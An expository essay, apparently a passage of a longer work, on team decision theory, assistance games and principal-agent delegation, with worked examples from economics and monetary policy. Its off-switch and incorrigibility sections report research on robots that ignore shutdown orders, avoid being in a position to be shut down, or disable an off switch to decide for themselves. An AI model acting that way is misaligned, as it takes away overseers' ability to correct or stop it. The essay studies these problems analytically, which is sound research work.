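Ana's choice depends on what she expects the robot to do. If she thinks it will choose A with probability p, then A is worth 10p to her and B is worth 5(1 − p), so she chooses A only if p is above one third. A robot that had learned from people who always chose B would expect Ana to choose B, and given that expectation, it would be right to keep choosing B.

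A short conversation would solve this problem. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) discusses another remedy, team reasoning, which allows a team to count as an agent. Ana would ask what the two of them should do, see that the answer is A, and do her part. But she gets 0 if the robot doesn't reason the same way. And if B also gave them 10, A and B would be equally good, so they would need a convention, as drivers do about which side of the road to use.

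### When it is enough to improve one part at a time

In 1962 Radner found conditions that rule out this kind of trap. *A Class of Team Problems with Discrete Action Spaces* (de Waal and van Schuppen, 2000) summarises them in terms of costs, but they can also be stated in terms of payoffs. Each decision must be a continuous quantity, and the payoff must be a smooth, concave function of the decisions. Concave means that a plan halfway between two others has a payoff at least as high as the average of theirs. The expected payoff must also stay finite when the plan changes slightly. Under these conditions, a plan is the best joint plan if no member, given what she knows, can raise the expected payoff by slightly changing her own decision.

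The payoff is like the height of a hill. If the ground is smooth, and level in both Ana's direction and the robot's, it is level in every direction, including those in which both move at once. On a concave hill, the only level ground is at the top.

When a shared payoff is concave but not smooth, principal and agent can get stuck at a point that they could improve on only by changing their actions together. Suppose Ana and the robot each build half of a flood wall, bricks cost nothing, and the payoff is the height of the lower half. If both halves are 3 metres high, neither builder gains by going higher alone, but both would gain if they both went to 4. This payoff is concave, but it is not smooth where the two halves are equal.

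The game with A and B fails the condition because nobody can choose something between A and B. Letting the players randomise doesn't help. If each tosses a fair coin, the expected payoff is 3.75, compared with an average of 7.5 for the two plans, so the payoff dips between them. Many practical decisions also lack intermediate options. De Waal and van Schuppen were interested in networks where each computer either runs a task itself or sends it to another machine, and they developed a substitute for concavity that covers some two-player problems with discrete choices.

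Even finding the best plan can be hard. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, Radner showed that simple linear rules are optimal when all the random quantities follow normal distributions and the cost is quadratic, but Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Varaiya adds that linear rules can stop being optimal even in Radner's case if one member's action affects what another member observes. The action then both changes the world and gives the other member information, as when a robot learns what its principal wants by watching her.

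### A game in which only the human knows the reward

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a team problem of this kind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it as a Markov decision process with two players, a human and a robot. The transition probabilities depend on both players' actions, and both players receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state, aᴴ is the human's action and aᴿ is the robot's. The parameter θ describes what the human wants. It never changes and only the human can see it, but both players know the probability of each combination of θ and starting state.

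At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, and then see what the other did. Nobody has to instruct the robot to learn or the human to teach, because both activities raise their shared payoff.

In one example, the human wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

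The robot gets no more information after this, so it should choose as if θ equaled its average estimate. It should make 90 staples if that average is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if it is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples. A robot that expects her to do whatever is best for her own turn would then infer that θ is below 0.5, estimate it at 0.25 on average, and make 90 staples. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she values both equally and makes 50 of each.

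| Her choice | Reward from her items | Robot's choice | Reward from its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. More generally, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each leads to 51, so one of each is better when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446) and, by symmetry, below 51/92 (about 0.554). A human who considered only her own turn would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

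This is a problem for any system that learns by assuming that people demonstrate the best way to do a task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that had to learn which parts of a map were valuable. An expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teaching demonstration visited both valuable areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after teaching demonstrations than after expert ones, although the human in these tests was also simulated.

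### Turning two decision-makers into one

They also proved that the game reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker, a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. The human takes the action listed for her own θ. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which part of the state is hidden, and here the only hidden part is θ. So at least one best plan depends only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ.

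This reduction makes the problem much smaller than a general team problem, where each member may have a private history of observations and the coordinator would have to allow for all of them. But the reduced problem can still be very big. With three actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to choose from at every step for the human alone.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that the few earlier studies of such games, now usually called assistance games, used small grid worlds with around ten possible goals or fewer. It builds on techniques for solving other large games to scale the approach to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so size alone no longer limits assistance games to toy examples.

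Another difficulty is coordination. The best pair of policies is the best the players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ, but they could settle on a worse pair. In the paperclip game, they could adopt a perverse code in which two paperclips mean "make staples" and two staples mean "make paperclips". A human who wants only staples then makes two useless paperclips and gets 90 staples from the robot, whereas the usual code would give her 92. But if she alone abandons the perverse code, she gets two staples and 90 paperclips, which are worth 2 to her. The perverse code is therefore person-by-person optimal, like choosing B. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming both players to follow one plan is infeasible in reality, and leave open how a person and a robot would arrive at a good pair of policies.

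*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) makes progress on this by letting the pair learn over many rounds. In each round, the human sees the state of the world and the assistant sees only her actions. The benchmark is the best joint plan in hindsight, including plans that would require both players to know the state. The paper gives both players efficient algorithms, with which their average payoff approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the benchmark. The shortfall from that level shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a better fraction is computationally intractable.

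The assistant can use any of a broad family of standard learning methods, so the two players need to agree on less in advance, but the human still has to follow an algorithm of her own. The 63 per cent figure is a worst-case guarantee, so a particular pair may do much better. In general, though, two players who want exactly the same thing can't be sure of getting more than that with a practical amount of computation.

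### When the robot misjudges whether she is teaching

People differ in how much they teach, and a robot may misjudge how much a person is teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a human literal if she simply does the task well and pedagogic if she chooses actions that inform the robot. A literal robot assumes the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes she is pedagogic.

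In their example, a robot has to work out whether it may walk on the grass. If the human doesn't mind, a literal human is as likely to take the pavement as to cross the lawn, while a pedagogic human always crosses the lawn to show the robot that it's allowed. Suppose the robot initially thinks it equally likely that walking on the grass is allowed or forbidden, and then sees the human take the pavement. A robot that assumes she is literal raises its probability that the grass is forbidden to two thirds. A robot that assumes she is pedagogic becomes certain, because a pedagogic human who didn't mind would have crossed the lawn. If that assumption is wrong and she is literal, the robot has ruled out something that may well be true, whereas a robot that mistakes a pedagogic human for a literal one has only learned less than it could have.

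Milli and Dragan prove that the same asymmetry holds in every common-payoff game. They assume that each robot responds as well as possible to the human it expects, and that a pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human would. From best to worst, allowing for ties, the pairs rank as follows:

1. A pedagogic human with a pedagogic robot
2. A pedagogic human with a literal robot
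3. A literal human with a literal robot
4. A literal human with a pedagogic robot

The proof compares each pair in the list with the next. The first pair beats the second because the pedagogic robot is designed for a pedagogic human. The second does at least as well as the third because, by the assumption about how humans teach, replacing the pedagogic human with a literal one can't help. The fourth pair, a literal human with a pedagogic robot, ranks last because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human.

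They then tested the robots on demonstrations by 60 people, who moved around grids where some colours of tile lost them points. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others also earned whatever points a learner scored after watching them. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. But it also did slightly worse than the literal robot when people were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant.

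Real teachers apparently don't teach the way the pedagogic model expects. It was the better description of only 70 per cent of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, which accounts for only part of the gap. A more accurate model of people didn't fix the problem either. A model can predict behaviour better overall and still be worse at inferring what someone wants, because inference depends on how the probability of an action differs from one goal to another. Milli and Dragan suggest that it may be wiser to build simple robots that people find easy to teach.

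### Why uncertainty makes deference worthwhile

A robot with almost any goal has some reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve much when it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot that maximises the human's utility would leave the switch alone. The robot has an action in mind and can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. Only the human knows what the action is worth to her.

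Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 to the principal and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −10.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for her decision | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting is best because she will stop the robot only when stopping it is better for her, and the robot wants whatever is better for her. The paper proves that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as for free information, which can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

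The incentive disappears if the robot is sure what the action is worth. If it is certain the value is 10, it expects 10 whether it acts or waits, so even a tiny chance that she presses the switch by mistake makes acting better.

An uncertain robot can still have reason to defer to a human who makes some mistakes. In the example, if she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 10e. This beats acting at once as long as e is below 0.3, the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. For a human who doesn't meet this standard, the paper gives the example of an unaccompanied toddler in a self-driving car, who shouldn't have access to an off switch. A robot that defers because waiting is worth more will stop deferring to anyone it considers a worse judge than itself.

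Making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants might make it defer more, but it also makes the robot less useful. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from, because it then often proposes the wrong one. The argument also treats the human's decision as the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if there were another source, the robot might have an incentive to disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

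### When the robot's model of her is wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects that these results assume the robot has a correct model of what the human might want. In his example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a programming error that turns the minus sign into a plus, so it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

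When θ is 1, the human tells the faulty robot to shut down. Under the robot's model, shutting down is never the right choice, so it treats her order as a mistake and keeps running. This happens in 5 per cent of cases and loses 50 each time, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Since no other case yields more than 2, no orders the human gives can make the robot worth using.

If engineers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, she can ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that starts on the risky one, for an average payoff of 0.9. But a faulty robot that knows about the hard-coding has a reason to avoid situations where she can give the order, and Carey shows that the losses return if it succeeds.

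Defenders of the off-switch game can fairly reply that the theorem doesn't cover the faulty robot, because that robot doesn't have the human's payoff. But this doesn't help her much, since people want off switches mainly for machines that have gone wrong. Carey adds that errors in the prior cause similar trouble. A robot that had the correct formula but ruled out θ = 1 from the start would value the risky action at 2 and would also dismiss her order.

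### When the robot knows something she doesn't

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows at least as much as the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and keeps everything else favourable. The players have the same payoff and the same correct model, and the human is perfectly rational.

In their main example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Both receive 0 if the code doesn't run. If it does, they receive the following:

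| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks first. She then learns nothing about the code from being asked, so she decides by its average value. She refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

If an assistant with legacy code asks, she will refuse on version 1.0, where the code works, and agree on version 2.0, where it doesn't. Asking is therefore worth −0.5, while running the code without asking is worth 1. With modern code, her answers are right on both versions, so the assistant should ask. The best joint plan is to run legacy code immediately and ask only about modern code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This plan means the assistant sometimes runs legacy code on version 2.0,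 even though she would have stopped it if she had known everything.

If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision correctly, for an average payoff of 2, and the assistant would have no reason to act alone. Garber and colleagues prove in general that if one player's observations add nothing to what the other already knows, the better-informed player can make the decision alone without reducing the payoff. The robot can therefore always defer to a better-informed human, and never needs to defer when it is better informed itself. The same holds if one player can communicate everything it has observed, because the other can then make the decision.

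Between these extremes, giving the human more information can reduce deference. Suppose she doesn't know which version she has. She will then approve everything, so the assistant can always ask and still achieve the best possible average payoff, 0.5. Once she learns her version, the only best plan has the assistant run legacy code without asking. The expected payoff rises to 1.75, but she loses her veto over half of the cases. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the robot less information, or letting the players exchange limited messages, can also make the robot defer less.

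These results assume that asking is free, that the game lasts one round, and that both players follow the best joint plan. A principal who isn't sure that the robot's payoff matches hers might reasonably prefer a robot that always asks. In the file game, always asking would lower her expected payoff from 1.75 to 1, so a robot with exactly her payoff would have no reason to do so.

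## Can a principal do better with an agent whose utility function differs from hers?

Theories of delegation usually predict that a principal will prefer the less biased of two agents, a prediction known as the Ally Principle (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009, *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*). In earlier examples, some agents were worth having despite their different aims because they could do more than the principal, and the bird needed a different reward because it planned badly. Economists have also found cases where the agent plans well and the principal gains because their utility functions differ.

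### A manager who ignores half the costs

Two firms sell the same product. Each unit costs 6 to make, and the price is 18 minus the total number of units the two firms make. Their managers choose quantities at the same time. If both maximise profit, each makes 4 units, the price is 10, and each firm earns 16.

Now suppose one owner hires a manager who counts only half the cost, perhaps because she pays him a lower salary and a bonus of 3 per unit. She makes sure the rival knows this. The manager wants to make (15 − r)/2 units when the rival makes r, and the rival wants to make (12 − q)/2 when the manager makes q. Both conditions hold when the manager makes 6 and the rival makes 3. The price falls to 9, the owner's profit is 18, and the rival's is 9.

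The owner gains 2 because the rival cuts its output. A manager who shared her objective couldn't get the same result by announcing that he would make 6 units. If the rival believed him and made 3, the manager would earn more by making only 4.5. The rival would foresee this, and both firms would go back to making 4.

Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd analysed such incentives in 1987, as did Sklivas. But the rival's owner can hire the same kind of manager. The table gives the first firm's profit, then the rival's.

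| | Rival's manager counts the full cost | Rival's manager counts half |
|---|---|---|
| First manager counts the full cost | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
| First manager counts half | 18, 9 | 10, 10 |

Each owner earns more with a manager who counts only half the cost, whatever the rival does. But if both hire such managers, each owner earns 10, instead of the 16 each would earn if both managers cared only about profit. If the owners can choose any bonus, they settle on a bonus of 2.4 per unit, and each firm makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52. Both owners would be better off if a law required managers to care only about profit.

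Which difference in goals helps the principal depends on the situation. Sklivas found that delegating to managers whose goals differ from the owners' makes firms that compete on quantity more competitive, but makes firms that compete on price behave more like a cartel. A manager who cares less about sales sets a higher price, which encourages the rival to raise its price too. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, show that this contrast between quantity and price competition disappears if owners have enough control over their managers' incentives, for example by also tying pay to the rival's profit.

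The order of moves matters too. If both managers maximise profit and one chooses first, his firm makes 6 units and earns 18, while the other firm earns 9. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2011), in *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages*, show that only the owner whose manager chooses second should hire a biased manager. In this market, she would want him to count only a third of the cost. The first manager, expecting an aggressive response, would then make only 4 units and his firm would earn 8, while hers would make 6 and earn 12.

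All this works only if the rival knows about the manager's incentives. A secret bonus can't change what the rival expects, so it only leads the manager to make too many units. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos cite Michael Katz's result that delegation has no value if rivals can't observe it, though later work finds some value if rivals have a chance of observing the contract accurately. Many countries make listed companies publish what they pay their managers, but Katz objected that this reveals the amounts and not the rules used to set them. *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) tested a model of this kind on pay data and did not confirm its predictions.

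### A central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does

A central bank faces the public instead of a rival. Workers and firms agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If inflation turns out higher, labour is cheaper than they planned and output rises. *The Politics of Monetary Policy* (Alesina and Stella, 2010) uses a version of the model in which output, measured from its normal level, equals inflation minus expected inflation, plus a random shock.

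Suppose society wants no inflation and would like output to be 2 per cent above normal, because taxes and other distortions keep the normal level too low. Its loss is the square of the gap between output and its target, plus the square of inflation. Leaving shocks aside, if the public expects no inflation, a banker with exactly society's preferences will create 1 per cent inflation. Output rises by 1 per cent, and the loss falls from 4 to 2. But the public understands the banker's incentives, so it expects 2 per cent inflation, the only rate at which its expectations are correct. At that rate, the harm from any further inflation would outweigh the gain in output. Output is then no higher than it would have been without inflation, and the loss is 8.

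Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who gives inflation more weight than society does. Such a banker has less to gain from surprise inflation, so the public expects less inflation. The disadvantage appears when a shock hits after wages are set. Suppose the shock is equally likely to raise or lower output by 6 per cent, and the banker can respond to it.

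| Banker | Average inflation | Inflation after a bad shock | Output after a bad shock | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society's own weights | 2 | 5 | −3 | 26 |
| Twice the weight on inflation | 1 | 3 | −4 | 25 |
| Cares only about inflation | 0 | 0 | −6 | 40 |
| Society's own weights, and can keep a promise | 0 | 3 | −3 | 22 |

Doubling the weight the banker puts on inflation halves average inflation but makes output less stable, and society ends up slightly better off. A banker who cares only about inflation lets output absorb the whole shock, which is much worse for society than having no remedy.

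Rogoff proved that the ideal weight on inflation is "large, but finite". A banker with society's weights already makes the best trade-off between output and inflation when a shock hits, so changing it slightly does almost no harm, while even a slight cut in average inflation is a clear gain. Some extra weight therefore always helps. When the weight is enormous, inflation is already close to zero, so reducing it further gains almost nothing, but responding a little more to shocks would help a good deal. In this example, the best weight is about one and a half times society's, which gives a loss of 24.5.

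The government may regret its choice after a bad shock. The banker with twice the weight on inflation sets it at 3 per cent, but society would then prefer 4.5. Alesina and Stella show that the temptation to dismiss the banker grows with the size of the shock, so the arrangement works only if dismissal is difficult. They also describe Susanne Lohmann's result that dismissal should be difficult but not impossible. The banker then follows her own preferences in ordinary times and gives way after an extreme shock, so the government never has to dismiss her.

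Many countries have made their central banks independent since the 1980s. Alesina and Stella review several studies of rich countries that found lower inflation where central banks were more independent, and one of these found no effect on growth or unemployment. Other researchers found that the link with inflation weakened or vanished once they allowed for other differences between countries. These studies measured independence, not what the bankers wanted, so they don't show whether the bankers disliked inflation more than the public did.

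### An adviser with more to learn

A different utility function can also help when nobody else is reacting to the agent, because it can give the agent a reason to gather information. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) describes a president who appoints a minister to choose between two policies, L and R. Both of them get a utility of 1 from the right policy and 0 from the wrong one. Suppose the president is 90 per cent sure that R is right. The minister can find out for certain, but the effort lowers his utility by 0.15 and doesn't affect hers.

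A minister with the president's beliefs would raise his chance of being right from 0.9 to 1 by investigating. That gain of 0.1 isn't worth 0.15 of effort to him, so he picks R without investigating. A minister who thinks the two policies equally likely to be right gains 0.5 by investigating, so he investigates and picks the right policy every time. The president can trust his decision more than the first minister's, even though his initial beliefs are further from hers.

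A difference in preferences can have the same effect. Suppose the minister shares the president's 90 per cent belief but gets an extra 0.8 from choosing L, whether or not it is right. Without investigating, he expects 0.9 from either policy. If he investigates, he still chooses R when R is right, because 1 is more than 0.8, and he expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 1.08. The gain of 0.18 is worth the effort, so he investigates and the president always gets the right policy.

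In the full model, the minister also decides what to investigate and how thoroughly, and his utility falls in proportion to how much uncertainty he removes. Too much doubt can then also be a problem. At one rate of this loss, a minister who is 90 per cent sure of R learns nothing and is right 90 per cent of the time, by the president's reckoning. The undecided minister investigates, but he is also right only 90 per cent of the time. A minister who is 75 per cent sure of R does better than either. He is right 97.5 per cent of the time when R is correct and 67.5 per cent when L is, which the president expects to average 94.5 per cent. She therefore wants a minister who leans the same way as she does, but less strongly.

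*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) found a different mechanism, in which the principal can forbid some decisions. Suppose a shop owner has a buyer who can try to find out how many coats she will sell. Any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and her loss is the square of the error in the order. If the buyer learns nothing, they both want to order 50. She can give him more reason to learn the number by forbidding orders between 40 and 60. But if he tries and fails, his best options are 40 and 60, and either adds 100 to her expected loss as well as his.

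Suppose the buyer always wants to order 2 more coats than she does. When he doesn't know the number, he would most like to order 52, so she forbids orders between 42 and 62. Not knowing is as unpleasant for him as before, but if he breaks the tie between 42 and 62 in her favour, his order is only 8 away from her own favourite. This adds 64 to her loss instead of 100. When he does learn the number, his bias adds 4 on average. If he fails to learn it half the time, her average loss falls by 18 because of the closer order and rises by 2 because of his bias.

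Ball and Gao prove that, for a range of effort costs, the principal prefers an agent with a small bias to one with none. A large bias would do her more harm than good, because the harm grows with the square of the bias.

### What a perfectly matched agent could do instead

The first firm's profit-maximising manager failed only because nobody would have believed his promise. If he could have visibly committed to making 6 units before the rival chose, he would have earned his owner 18 while wanting exactly what she wanted. More generally, an agent with a different utility function is always following some plan, and an agent that shares the principal's utility function would get her the same result if it could commit to that plan as early and as visibly. It could also commit to a better plan if there were one.

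The argument assumes that other people respond only to what the agent will do. Bostrom pointed out that they may also care what its goals are, in which case copying the plan might not be enough.

Delegating a decision to a machine may be one way to gain this power. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which delegating to preset autonomous agents seemed to work as a commitment, because participants couldn't change course during the game. This mechanism doesn't require the agent's utility function to differ from the principal's. The review also reports that delegation can lead to more selfish behaviour and even cheating.

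The argument also applies to Rogoff's banker. In the table, a banker with society's weights who could keep a promise of zero average inflation reduced the loss to 22, lower than under even the best banker with extra weight on inflation. *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) argues that a central bank may manage this without any special device, and reputation is one possible reason. Suppose there are no shocks, and the public responds to a broken promise by expecting 2 per cent inflation for one period. Breaking the promise lowers the loss by 2 now and raises it by 4 in the next period, so the bank keeps its promise if it cares at least half as much about the next period as about this one. With shocks, though, the public may be unable to tell a broken promise from a justified response to a shock.

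Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, proposed tying the banker's rewards to inflation. In the example, a penalty of 4 for each percentage point of inflation leads a banker with society's preferences to the loss of 22. Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, gets the same result from a banker who aims for less inflation than society wants, here −2 per cent. The two bankers' objectives are equivalent. If π is inflation, Svensson's banker replaces society's π² with (π + 2)², which equals π² + 4π + 4. The 4π is Walsh's penalty, and the constant 4 doesn't affect the banker's choices.

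Once we count the penalty, neither banker has society's utility function by the formula v = au + b. The right difference in utilities can therefore work as well as a power to commit, but no better. It may also be easier to arrange. *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited* (Persson and Tabellini, 2024) shows that a contract can fully replace commitment if its terms can depend on all the relevant circumstances, but not if some of them can't be verified. *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored* (Herrendorf and Lockwood, 1997) found that when such limits leave part of the problem unsolved, a banker who puts extra weight on inflation can still be worth having, even alongside a contract or a target.

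None of these arrangements works if the government can undo it at will. *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* objects that contracts between governments and central banks "merely relocate" the problem, since a government that wants surprise inflation may not enforce the penalty. Rogoff (2021), in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, recalls that referees made a similar objection to his proposal. He answers that an independent bank creates enough obstacles to interference to make a difference. Those obstacles are not permanent, and Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) observe that central bank independence has appeared under threat in recent years.

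Letting the minister commit to investigating would not help the president, because a minister who shares her beliefs would not want to promise an investigation that takes more effort than he expects it to be worth. But even this minister does not strictly share her utility function, because she cares only about the policy and he also cares about his own effort. A minister who cared only about the policy would investigate whenever it might change his decision, and she would get the right policy every time. If she counted his effort as he does, she would agree that the investigation wasn't worth an effort of 0.15, and she would have no reason to prefer the undecided minister. Similarly, the shop owner would not need to forbid any orders if learning took the buyer no effort. In both cases, the useful bias offsets an existing difference between the principal's and the agent's utility functions.
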